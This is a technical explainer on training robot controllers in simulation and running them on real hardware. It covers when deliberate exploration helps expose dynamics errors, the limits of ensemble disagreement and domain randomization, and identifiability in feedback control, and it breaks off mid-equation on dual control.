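# Deliberate exploration on real hardware when a simulation-trained policy may be wrong about the dynamics

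## Simulators, real machines and the argument for experimenting

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control software in a computer simulation and then running it on a real machine. Engineers have used it for walking robots, racing drones and robot hands. No simulation matches its machine exactly, so software that performed perfectly in simulation can fail on the hardware, sometimes dangerously. One response is to have the machine experiment by taking some actions to learn about its physics, even if they don't help with its task. Experiments on hardware take time and can break things, so it isn't obvious that a machine should run them.

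### A robot, a puck and a table

Suppose a robot arm has to move a puck to a marked spot on a table, and nobody has measured the friction between the puck and the table. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) uses a task of this kind, and its vocabulary is standard in the field.

The *state* is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment. For the arm and puck, it had 52 numbers, covering the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and the position, orientation and motion of the puck. An *action* is what the robot does next, here a set of target angles for seven joints. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. The *dynamics* are how the state changes in response to each action, written as a probability distribution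 $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ over the next state given the current state and action. Friction is part of the dynamics, so engineers can't change it by rewriting the policy.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task, with a fixed number of steps. At every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that scores how things stand. In the puck task the reward is 0 when the puck is close enough to the target and −1 otherwise, so an episode in which the puck arrives after 40 steps and stays put scores −40. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

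$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $T$ the number of steps and $r$ the reward. The search works by trial and error. Actions that led to higher totals become more likely, and over very many episodes the network improves. Engineers call this reinforcement learning.

The main reason to train in a *simulator*, a program that computes an approximate version of the dynamics, is that it can run far more episodes than a real robot can. A real arm pushes one puck at a time, and somebody has to put the puck back. A modern simulator runs thousands of arms at once, faster than real time, and resets them automatically. The other reason is safety. Early in training the policy's actions are close to random, and Peng and colleagues point out that a learning robot can endanger itself and its surroundings. Collisions in a simulator do no physical damage.

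The policy can fail when it moves to the real table. Suppose the target lies beyond the arm's reach, so the arm has to shove the puck and let it slide. A puck that leaves the gripper at speed $v$ slides a distance $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator has $\mu = 0.2$ and the target is half a metre away, the policy will learn to shove the puck at about 1.4 metres per second, which works every time in simulation. On a real table with $\mu = 0.3$, the same shove leaves the puck 17 centimetres short. If the real value is 0.1, the puck slides a metre and may fall off the table.

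Before the shove, the network's inputs are the same on all three tables, so its output is the same too. The policy's "confidence" can mean how tightly it concentrates its probability on a single action. It can also mean the estimate, which many training methods produce, of the total reward the policy will earn from each state. Both come from simulated episodes and carry over to the real table unchanged.

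People use "sim-to-real gap" for both the mismatch in physics and the trouble it causes. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap. They define the performance gap for a particular policy as the difference between its expected totals in the two environments, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap. If the target is within reach, the arm can keep the gripper behind the puck and push at 5 centimetres per second. When the gripper stops, the puck slides on for about half a millimetre, and it hardly matters whether $\mu$ is 0.2 or 0.3. The simulator's friction is still wrong, but the error barely affects this policy until somebody moves the target out of reach.

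### What the robot lacks and what the simulator lacks

If the arm makes the same shove twenty times, the puck will stop in twenty slightly different places because of noise from dust, vibration and small delays in the motors. The robot can learn how wide the scatter is, but it can't predict where within it the next puck will stop. The friction, by contrast, has a definite value that the robot doesn't know but could estimate well from twenty measured slides. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is called *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

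Epistemic uncertainty is usually summarised as the part that more data reduces, unlike noise, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves find the word "reducible" blurry. If dust causes some of the scatter, a camera sharp enough to detect the dust would make part of the "noise" predictable. The source of the data matters too. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, fixes the outcome at one location. All the data come from a second location, where outcomes are coin flips regardless of the bit. A million observations from the second location leave the uncertainty about the first at exactly one bit, while a single observation from the first removes it. The slow push is nearly such a case. The puck's stopping points under friction of 0.2 and 0.3 are about a fifth of a millimetre apart, too close for an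 ordinary camera to distinguish, so unless the arm can measure the force of the push, a month of slow pushes reveals almost nothing about how far a shoved puck will slide.

The simulator's mistakes can also be divided into parameter errors and structural errors. In a *parameter error*, the equations are right but a value in them is wrong, such as a friction setting of 0.2 for a table with 0.3. A *structural error* is one that no setting of the parameters can repair. For example, if the real tabletop sags in the middle, a puck sliding along one edge curves inward, but in a simulator that assumes a perfectly flat table, the puck goes straight whatever the friction setting. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the examples of a simulator that leaves out the twisting of a cable or the softness of a gripper pad.

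Whether an error is structural depends on which parameters the simulator has. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose pulls on a real office drawer keep stalling, although the simulated drawer opens easily. Force measurements reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. Once engineers add both to the simulator, they only have to find the right values, which is easier. Until then, calibration can make matters worse by hiding the problem. For example, fitting friction to shots that cross the sagging part of the table gives a compromise value that matches those shots but is wrong for others. The monograph recommends testing a fitted simulator at speeds, loads and points of contact that the fitting data did not include.

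Structural error is also the harder kind for a robot to detect from its own uncertainty estimates. A robot can maintain a probability distribution over friction values that correctly reflects uncertainty between 0.1 and 0.4. But if none of the models it considers includes sag, it assigns sag no probability, and its estimated uncertainty can shrink towards zero while its predictions stay wrong.

### Four ways to handle the puck

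In *ordinary operation* the robot runs its policy to get the puck to the target, and never chooses an action for the information it would reveal. It is still ordinary operation if the robot's engineers learn from the results, for example by logging every slow push and refitting the simulator's friction each night. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) calls such updating passive adaptation, and treats it as a serious option, distinct from never updating the simulator.

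In *random exploration*, the robot adds small random changes to the policy's actions or occasionally replaces one with a random action. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this naive exploration in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. It is common because it is easy to program. On the table, the gripper jitters, mostly in empty air or nudging the puck by a few millimetres, and it shoves the puck cleanly only by luck.

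In *deliberate exploration*, the robot shoves the puck on purpose, toward open table if that is safer than toward the target, and measures where it stops. Since $\mu = v^2/(2gd)$, one slide at a known speed gives a noisy estimate of friction, even if the shove is badly aimed. Memmel, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) make this point in *ASID* with a ball of unknown mass. A robot needs to know the mass to hit the ball to a chosen spot, but almost any contact with the ball is enough to learn the mass. A poor simulator can therefore be accurate enough for designing the experiment even when it is not accurate enough for the task. The experiment may be a *probe*, a short manoeuvre added to normal work, or the robot may temporarily hand control to an *exploration policy*, which is trained to gather informative data instead of completing the task.

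*Forced exploration* is deliberate exploration required by a rule outside the policy. The idea is familiar from bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Forced Exploration in Bandit Problems* (Qi, Guo and Zhu, 2023) describes an algorithm that counts the turns since each machine was last played. It normally plays the machine with the best average so far, but when any count reaches a threshold, it must play the machine that has gone unplayed the longest. For the puck, a rule might require the robot to make a fast shove if it has made none in 200 episodes, whatever action its policy estimates to be best.

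Such a rule is meant to address the false confidence described above. A robot that experiments only when its own estimates are highly uncertain won't experiment when those estimates are confidently wrong. An outside rule doesn't depend on the robot's estimates, but it will also cause some unnecessary shoves on tables where the simulator was right.

### The argument

The case for experimenting on the real machine has five premises.

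1. Confidence learned in simulation can be wrong. A policy's predicted reward can be high, and its choice of action firm, on a machine where it will fail.
2. Ordinary operation may not reveal the error. The data that the robot collects while doing its task can look the same under the true dynamics and the simulator's.
3. Designed experiments can reveal the error with little data. Some actions lead to clearly different outcomes under different dynamics, as the 1.4-metre-per-second shove does on tables with friction of 0.2 and 0.3.
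4. What the experiments teach can be worth more than they risk. The benefit is better performance and fewer accidents in later episodes. The price is lost time, wear and possible damage now.
5. The harm can be bounded. Engineers can hold the experiments to a stated limit on harm while the dynamics are still uncertain.

If all five hold for a given machine, it should take some actions because of what they will reveal.

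Each premise is qualified by "can" or "may", so engineers need to check whether it holds for their robot before concluding that the robot should experiment. If the simulator's friction was already right, the experimental shoves are wasted. If the friction was wrong but the task itself involves fast shoves, the engineers will see the puck miss, and passive adaptation may correct the simulator without any experiment. A better friction estimate is also of little use to a robot that will push only ten more pucks, but an afternoon of experiments could be worthwhile for one that will push a hundred thousand.

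The last two premises both concern harm, but they are separate. One is about comparing what an experiment teaches on average with the harm it does on average, so a large enough benefit could outweigh a one-in-fifty chance of wrecking the arm. The other is a bound on harm, which rules out some experiments however much they would teach. Engineers can impose a bound by stating the task as a constrained decision problem, in which the robot seeks reward subject to a cap on expected harm. They can also confine the robot to a *safe set* of states, those currently judged safe to visit at a stated level of confidence, or keep a cautious *fallback policy* ready to take over.

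The claim that harm can be bounded deserves the most suspicion, because it is in tension with the first premise, that the robot's model of the table may be wrong. Saying in advance that a shove won't send the puck off the edge requires a model to predict how far it will slide. Starting with gentle shoves and leaving a wide margin both help, but how gentle and how wide they need to be also depends on the dynamics. Holding both premises therefore requires an assumption about the real machine that is weaker than "the simulator is right" but still strong enough to limit the damage.

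The main alternative to experimenting is to train for robustness, usually by domain randomization. This method trains one policy on many simulated tables with different frictions, masses and delays until it can handle whatever the real table turns out to be like, without any experiments on the real machine.

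## When confidence learned in simulation is wrong

A robot's "confidence" can mean several different quantities, and none of them directly measures whether its policy will work on the real machine. If the robot could detect when its simulator was wrong, it would need few deliberate experiments, because it could do its job, monitor its confidence, and stop when that confidence fell.

### What the confidence signals measure

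The *predicted return*, the estimate of the total reward still to come, carries over from simulation unchanged. On a real table, it is more likely to be too high than too low, because training selects the policy that scores best in the simulator, and a policy can score well by exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

The *spread of the policy's actions* is closer to a measure of how much precision mattered in simulation than of how certain the chosen action is to work. A slow push succeeds at many speeds, so training does little to narrow the policy's choice of speed. The shove succeeds only near 1.4 metres per second, so training concentrates the policy on that speed, and the narrow spread makes the policy look most certain about the action that a friction error would cause to fail.

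To measure *ensemble disagreement*, engineers train several networks to predict the next state, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. They then compute the variance of the predictions,

$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)} - \bar{s}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of networks, $\hat{s}^{(m)}$ is the next state that network $m$ predicts, and $\bar{s}$ is the average prediction. Where data are plentiful the networks converge on one answer, and where data are thin they guess differently. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, gives the standard favourable account, in which disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. "Familiar" here means similar to the training data, and a table with friction of 0.3 can look exactly like one with 0.2.

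A *posterior over simulator parameters* is a probability distribution over settings such as friction or mass, which engineers update with recordings from the real machine. It comes closest to measuring what the robot doesn't know. In *Uncertainty Aware System Identification with Universal Policies*, Semage, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022) tested 25 parameter settings on simulated robots, using a policy suited to each setting, and fitted a statistical model relating the settings to the scores. They then drew 250 plausible versions of the model and found the best setting under each. The more those 250 settings differ, the more epistemic uncertainty remains. They handled noise separately and assumed that the robot knows the noise's variance.

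A posterior can still become very narrow around a wrong value. In *DROPO*, Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2023) filled one side of a box with steel bolts and the other with bubble wrap. They guided a robot arm by hand through a single 13-second movement of the box, then fitted a simulator to the recording using several methods. Along one axis, DROPO put the box's centre of mass 1.2 centimetres from the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 millimetres. An older method, DROID, put it 2.8 centimetres from the middle on the opposite side, with a standard deviation below a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. The estimates are 4 centimetres apart, so at least one is off by 2 centimetres or more. Both methods fit ranges for randomized training, not strict posteriors, but anyone who read the widths as certainty would be badly misled. A third method, BayesSim, does estimate a posterior. One version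 put the centre of mass outside the box, but with a standard deviation of over 50 centimetres.

### How much a small error can cost

The *simulation lemma*, an old result that Wagenmaker and colleagues restate, bounds the damage from a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Suppose also that for every state, action and step, the simulated and real distributions over the next state differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Then the policy $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ that is best in the simulator satisfies

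$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}}) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 2H^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the real machine.

The $H^2$ comes from comparing runs of one policy side by side in the simulator and on the real machine. At each step, the two runs diverge with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and after that their rewards can differ by at most $H$ over the rest of the episode. Over $H$ steps, the expected totals differ by at most $H \times \varepsilon \times H = H^2\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may overestimate the reward of the policy that training picked and also underestimate the reward of the one that training should have picked.

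With 50 steps, the highest possible return is 50. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most $2 \times 2{,}500 \times 0.001 = 5$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 50, so it rules out nothing, and the predicted return alone can be off by 25.

An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a demanding standard. Suppose noise scatters the puck's position after one step with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the simulator predicts the scatter correctly but the average position slightly wrong. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the predicted average must be within about 0.025 millimetres of the true one. Without noise, any two predictions that differ have a total variation distance of 1, however close together they are.

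This bound is too loose to predict failure, because it assumes that every error has the worst possible consequences. An error in friction, for example, hardly affects a slow push. But the bound does mean that a simulator's single-step accuracy is not enough reason to trust its 50-step forecast.

### When all the models share the mistake

What an ensemble can detect depends on how its members differ. Five networks trained on a million simulated slides, all with friction of 0.2, will predict the same slide for the shove. On a table with friction of 0.3, they will all be wrong, and their disagreement will be close to zero.

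If simulators with friction settings from 0.1 to 0.4 replace the networks, their predictions for the same shove range from 1 metre at the lowest friction to 25 centimetres at the highest. This disagreement is a useful warning that friction matters. But on the sagging table, the simulators disagree only about how far the puck goes, and all of them get its direction wrong. Disagreement can therefore warn of a parameter error if engineers thought to vary that parameter, but it can't directly reveal a structural error that every simulator shares.

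Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured this most clearly in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They trained three networks to predict what happens next from camera images of Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed, pretrained vision network first converted each image into a list of numbers. Khan and Šiljak then ran 200 pairs of episodes. The episodes in each pair were identical until they changed something partway through one of them. The networks predicted one step ahead from the last three actual images.

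When the floor turned slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged episodes went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any other change did, to 1.13 times normal.

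Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the training data. The block moved only while the pusher touched it, and the friction never varied, so the latest image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. The networks therefore learned to ignore how the block had been moving. To check this, they replaced the earlier images with copies of the latest one, which removed all trace of motion. One-step errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. The original three-image windows did contain usable information about the floor, since a separate small classifier could often use them to tell the slippery floor from the normal one. But all three networks had learned to ignore that information, so it did not make their predictions differ.

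The experiment covers only one simulated task and three networks, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training doesn't explain that result. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on varied friction would very likely fix this case. The general problem would remain, because training doesn't push a network to represent anything that stays constant throughout, and the next real floor may differ in something other than friction.

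Disagreement carries some information about error. With the physics unchanged, Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error one step ahead, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the situations perfectly by error and 0 that it was useless for ranking them. But planners typically use disagreement to judge longer imagined sequences, and by the fifteenth imagined step the correlation was 0.22. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, for five networks of the same general type, the correlation depended on how the actions were chosen. It was 0.678 when they came from a policy doing the task, and 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. This limits how useful disagreement is to a robot deciding whether to try something new, because it was informative only near the behaviour that the robot already knew.

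A more direct signal is the *observed prediction error*, the gap between what the model predicted and what then happened. It roughly doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared it with disagreement on a simulated moon lander, using 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. Each signal was scored by AUROC, the probability that it is higher at a moment after the fault than at a comparable moment without one, so guessing would score 0.5. Observed prediction error averaged 0.874 and disagreement 0.720. Those averages overstate how well both signals detect wrong dynamics, because five of the nine faults changed the recorded observations but not the physics.

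The physical fault that was hardest to detect changed only what the main engine did when it fired. Observed error was the best of eight detectors on this fault, but it scored just 0.636. Mittag and colleagues had set its alarm cautiously from normal flights, and it took on average the full 334 steps that remained, so in practice it never went off. Even a good error signal comes only after the robot has acted, so it can't show that a shove went wrong until the puck has stopped or left the table.

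### The case for training on many simulators

Domain randomization doesn't require the robot to detect that anything is wrong. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws the friction, masses and other settings from chosen ranges. Training searches for the policy with the best average score across these draws. If the real table resembles one of the simulated ones, the policy has in effect already been trained on it. A policy can also learn to adjust during use. Khan and Šiljak cite rapid motor adaptation, a method in which a legged robot estimates friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of its recent motion and corrects for them while walking.

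The method works on hardware, sometimes at the first attempt. Tiboni and colleagues fitted their randomization ranges to the 13-second recording and trained policies entirely in simulation. The real arm then pushed the lopsided box to within as little as 2 centimetres of its target. In *SPiDR*, As, Qu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with RAMU, a robust-training method, on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged walking robot. RAMU, which used only one simulator setting, followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR, which trains on randomized simulators, completed every trial without a fall. The two methods differ in other ways, but As and colleagues think the missing randomization is the main reason for RAMU's falls.

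A policy can complete its task and still break a safety limit on the way, and SPiDR's main purpose is to prevent that. It keeps a separate *cost* alongside the reward. On the Go1, the cost is 1 at every step in which any joint is close to the end of its range, where the legs may hit each other. The policy has to maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget $d$. (The total gives less weight to later steps, by a factor $\gamma$ per step.)

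Plain domain randomization checks the budget against the average cost in simulation, which can be lower than the real cost. As and colleagues bound the difference with a relative of the simulation lemma:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(s,a)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the expected total cost, $L$ limits how sharply future cost can change between nearby states, and $D_W$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between the distributions of simulated and real next states. It measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. It is small when the simulated and real next states are close together, whereas total variation can still be large.

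Nobody can compute $D_W$ without the real dynamics, so SPiDR substitutes disagreement. At each training step, it gives the same state and action to several randomized simulators and adds up the variances of their predictions across the components of the state. The result, $v(s,a)$, joins the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy has to be. Wherever the simulators disagree, the policy uses up budget even if nothing bad happens, so it learns to do the task where they agree. In the simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policies within budget and added little computing time.

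As and colleagues tested this on the Go1 and on a remote-controlled race car, with ten trials per policy on the robot and five on the car. Policies trained with plain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because its slower policies stopped at the target while the plainly randomized ones overshot. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward when moved from simulation to hardware.

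Of the methods As and colleagues compared, only SPiDR kept within the limit in a simulated test with a structural error. The car's policy was trained on simplified equations of motion, and the test simulator added tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that no training setting could reproduce. SPiDR plausibly succeeded because the missing tyre forces matter most in fast, violent manoeuvres, where the simplified simulators' predictions also differ most. If so, caution about the parameters would also happen to protect against the structural error.

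### Where randomization stops

Choosing the ranges means trading accuracy against safety. Suppose the policy must shove the puck without having seen it slide before, the target is 50 centimetres away, and the table ends at 80. If training varies friction only from 0.18 to 0.22, a shove at 1.4 metres per second stops the puck within about 6 centimetres of the target on every simulated table. On a real table with friction of 0.1, the same shove sends the puck over the edge. If training covers 0.1 to 0.4 and the puck must never fall, the policy can shove at no more than about 1.25 metres per second. The puck then stops 10 centimetres short of the target at a friction of 0.2, and 30 centimetres short at 0.4. Measuring one slide first would remove most of this difficulty, because the policy could use it to estimate the table's friction.

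Researchers see the same trade-off in larger problems. Semage and colleagues warn that randomizing over the full range of every parameter produces overly robust policies that perform badly on any particular machine. In a test by Tiboni and colleagues with a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained with BayesSim's very wide ranges worked but moved forward more slowly than those trained with DROPO's narrower ranges.

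Widening the randomization ranges doesn't reliably make a policy safe either. As and colleagues widened the range of the simulated race car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy trained with plain randomization still exceeded the cost limit. Varying the throttle setting doesn't add the tyre forces missing from the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect randomization to fail in general when no setting of the simulator matches the real system.

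That may be slightly too pessimistic. In the same hopper test, Tiboni and colleagues deliberately made the simulated torso 1 kilogram too light and didn't let the fitting methods correct it. DROPO compensated by shifting and widening the ranges for the other three masses, and its policies did almost as well as one trained on the true hopper. Adjusting some parameters can make up for an error in one that can't be adjusted if their effects on the motion are similar enough. But changing friction can't make up for a missing effect that makes a puck curve, because no friction setting will make it curve.

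SPiDR's guarantee depends on the same condition. The proof that disagreement bounds the real gap assumes that the real dynamics lie within a fixed distance of the average of the randomized simulators. That distance enters the bound as a separate term, which As and colleagues call irreducible model mismatch. The puck's sideways drift on the sagging table belongs to this term. Running more simulators won't shrink it, and its size can't be determined from the simulation. The proof must also assume that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount, because identical predictions would give a penalty of zero however wrong they were.

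Choosing the weight $\lambda$ raises the same problem in practice. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and reducing it in trials on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is safe if the initial value is large enough, but choosing such a value takes some prior knowledge of how good the simulator is. The later adjustments also use real data, though with much less exposure than training on the hardware from scratch.

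Tangri and Calliess (2026) object in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that SPiDR's guarantee covers the training procedure and its assumed set of simulators, but doesn't certify a particular policy on a particular machine. They propose testing each new policy on data from an older one that is already running safely. Their method gives more weight to recorded episodes whose actions the new policy would be more likely to take. It then computes an upper confidence limit on the new policy's real cost, and engineers deploy the policy only if that limit is below the permitted cost. A poor simulator increases the amount of data the test needs but doesn't weaken its guarantee. The reweighting works only if the old policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one would take. For example, recordings of an arm that has only pushed slowly can't be used to test a policy that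 shoves.

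## Why ordinary operation can leave the dynamics hidden

Observed prediction error is the most direct warning that a simulator is wrong, but it depends on what the robot does. A robot can run for years with predictions as accurate as the noise allows, even if its simulator has the dynamics badly wrong. An example with one state and two unknown parameters shows how this can happen.

### Two robots that move alike

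Suppose a robot balances on two wheels. Its lean from upright at step $t$ is $x_t$, the push from its motor is $u_t$, and

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t.$$

Here $a$ is the factor by which the lean grows or shrinks in one step with the motor off, $b$ is the strength of the motor's effect, and $w_t$ is random noise from bumps in the floor. The policy pushes against the lean in proportion to it, $u_t = -k\,x_t$, where the *gain* $k$ is fixed. Substituting this into the first equation gives

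$$x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t + w_t.$$

The robot's recordings therefore depend on $a$ and $b$ only through $a - bk$. Recording the pushes as well adds no information, because each push is $-k$ times the lean.

When $k = 1$, a steady robot with a weak motor ($a = 1.0$, $b = 0.5$) behaves the same as a top-heavy one with a strong motor ($a = 1.5$, $b = 1.0$). In both, $a - bk = 0.5$, so the lean halves at every step apart from the noise, and no amount of data collected at this $k$ can distinguish them. If the simulator models the steady robot but the engineers have built the top-heavy one, the simulator will still predict the lean as accurately as the noise allows.

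Then someone lowers the gain to 0.4 to save the battery. The steady robot's factor becomes 0.8, and it still recovers from every bump. The top-heavy robot's factor becomes 1.1, so its lean grows tenfold in about 24 steps and it falls over.

The same thing happens in larger linear systems, as Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) show in the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*. There $x$ and $u$ are vectors, matrices $A$ and $B$ replace $a$ and $b$, and the policy is $u = Kx$. Adding any matrix $\Delta$ to $B$ and subtracting $\Delta K$ from $A$ leaves the motion unchanged, since

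$$(A - \Delta K) + (B + \Delta)K = A + BK.$$

The number of independent errors that can go undetected this way is the number of state variables times the number of inputs. For a linear system with the puck-pushing arm's 52 state variables and seven joint commands, that would be 364.

Gentle operation, like feedback, can hide the dynamics. Gentle driving uses only part of the force the road can supply, so a car's sensors record little about the maximum. Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that friction is only weakly observable until the tyre force reaches its peak. Researchers have tried to infer the limit from how force rises at small slips, but the measurements are noisy and the relationship doesn't hold on every surface. Ojala's method discards every data point below a chosen level of slip, so a car that never brakes hard can cover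 thousands of kilometres without producing a usable one.

### What a probe adds

The balancing robot can separate $a$ from $b$ by adding a small random push $e_t$ to its normal one:

$$u_t = -k\,x_t + e_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t + b\,e_t + w_t.$$

The robot knows each $e_t$ because it generated it, and $e_t$ is unrelated to the lean. It can therefore estimate $b$ by checking how much the next lean changes with the extra push. After $n$ steps, the standard error of that estimate is about

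$$\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_e\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the noise and the probe. If both are 0.1, then 100 steps give a standard error of 0.1. The two robots' values of $b$ differ by 0.5, or five standard errors, so the robot can tell which it is with near certainty. It then recovers $a$ by adding $bk$ to its estimate of $a - bk$.

The price is extra wobble. The long-run variance of the lean is

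$$\frac{\sigma_w^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2}{1 - (a - bk)^2},$$

so the probe raises it by 25% on the steady robot and by 100% on the top-heavy one. Before the experiment, nobody knows which of these it will be, because the size of the disturbance depends on the number that the probe is there to measure. Halving the probe cuts the increases to about 6% and 25%, but the robot then needs 400 steps for the same accuracy.

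Changing the gain can also distinguish the two robots, though less efficiently. Suppose the robot spends 50 steps at a gain of 1.0 and 50 at 1.2. The change in $a - bk$ gives an estimate of $b$ with a standard error of about 0.9, far too large to tell 0.5 from 1.0. A bigger change in gain would give a more precise estimate, but a gain of 0.4 might tip the robot over.

Control engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it keeps varying in enough independent ways to determine all the unknowns. For the balancing robot, the estimate depends on the average of the matrix

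$$\begin{bmatrix} x_t^2 & x_t u_t \\ x_t u_t & u_t^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Without the probe, $u_t$ is a fixed multiple of $x_t$, the determinant is zero, and infinitely many pairs $(a, b)$ fit equally well. With the probe, the determinant is the variance of the lean times the variance of the probe. (Divided by the noise variance and added up over the steps, this matrix is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveal about unknown parameters.)

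A model with more unknowns needs a more varied signal. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a signal $d_t$ is persistently exciting of order $n$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1} \\ \vdots \\ d_{t-n} \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} d_{t-1} & \cdots & d_{t-n} \end{pmatrix}\right] \succ 0.$$

An input is persistently exciting of order $n$ if no fixed weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero. A constant push has order one. So does a push that alternates between +1 and −1, because any two neighbouring values add to zero. Independent random pushes satisfy the condition for every $n$.

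Sometimes the job supplies the variation. If a person steers the balancing robot by changing its target lean $r_t$, the push becomes $-k(x_t - r_t)$, and the term $k r_t$ acts as a probe. A robot that somebody often steers back and forth may need no experiments to learn $b$, while one that stands still holding a tray provides much less information about it.

### How a controller stops learning

A robot that updates its model as it works can still have this problem. The simplest such scheme is *certainty-equivalent control*, which *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) describes as fitting a model to the data and then designing the policy as if the fitted model were true. The robot repeats both steps as new data arrive.

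Suppose the top-heavy robot works this way to minimize the average of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$, and its current estimates are $a = 1.06$ and $b = 0.5$. The best gain for its true dynamics is about 1.09, but the robot uses 0.88, the best gain for its estimates. It predicts that the lean will shrink by a factor of $1.06 - 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.62$ per step. The true factor is $1.5 - 1.0 \times 0.88$, which is also 0.62. Because the data match the prediction, the robot keeps using the wrong gain, and the average stays about 9% above its minimum.

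This is called *incomplete learning*, and it can happen even if the robot starts with different estimates. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) proved that when there is a finite list of candidate models, the estimates settle on one that matches the true model under the policy in use but may not be the true model. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) found that in a simpler decision problem, the estimates converge with positive probability to an uninformative and possibly wrong value.

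*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives an example of a system with two inputs, where the best policy uses each input in proportion to its estimated effect. If the robot wrongly estimates that the second input has no effect, it never uses that input and so never discovers the error.

A 9% loss may well be acceptable. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many adaptive controllers stay stable and follow their targets accurately despite large errors in their parameters. But the hidden error becomes dangerous when someone relies on the model outside the conditions that produced the data, as the engineers did when they lowered the gain.

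### Steering and investigating at once

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum began publishing on this problem in 1960. He observed that a controller for a machine with uncertain dynamics has to steer the machine towards its goal and also disturb it to learn how it responds. He called this combination *dual control*. The best action may steer the machine slightly less well now because what it reveals will improve later actions.

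In principle, the way to find that action is to treat the robot's uncertainty as part of its state. The balancing robot's uncertainty about $(a, b)$ can be a bell-shaped distribution with a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $P$. The lowest achievable expected cost $V$ then satisfies

$$V(x, m, P) = \min_u \Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[x^2 + u^2 + \alpha\, V(x', m', P')\big]\Big\},$$

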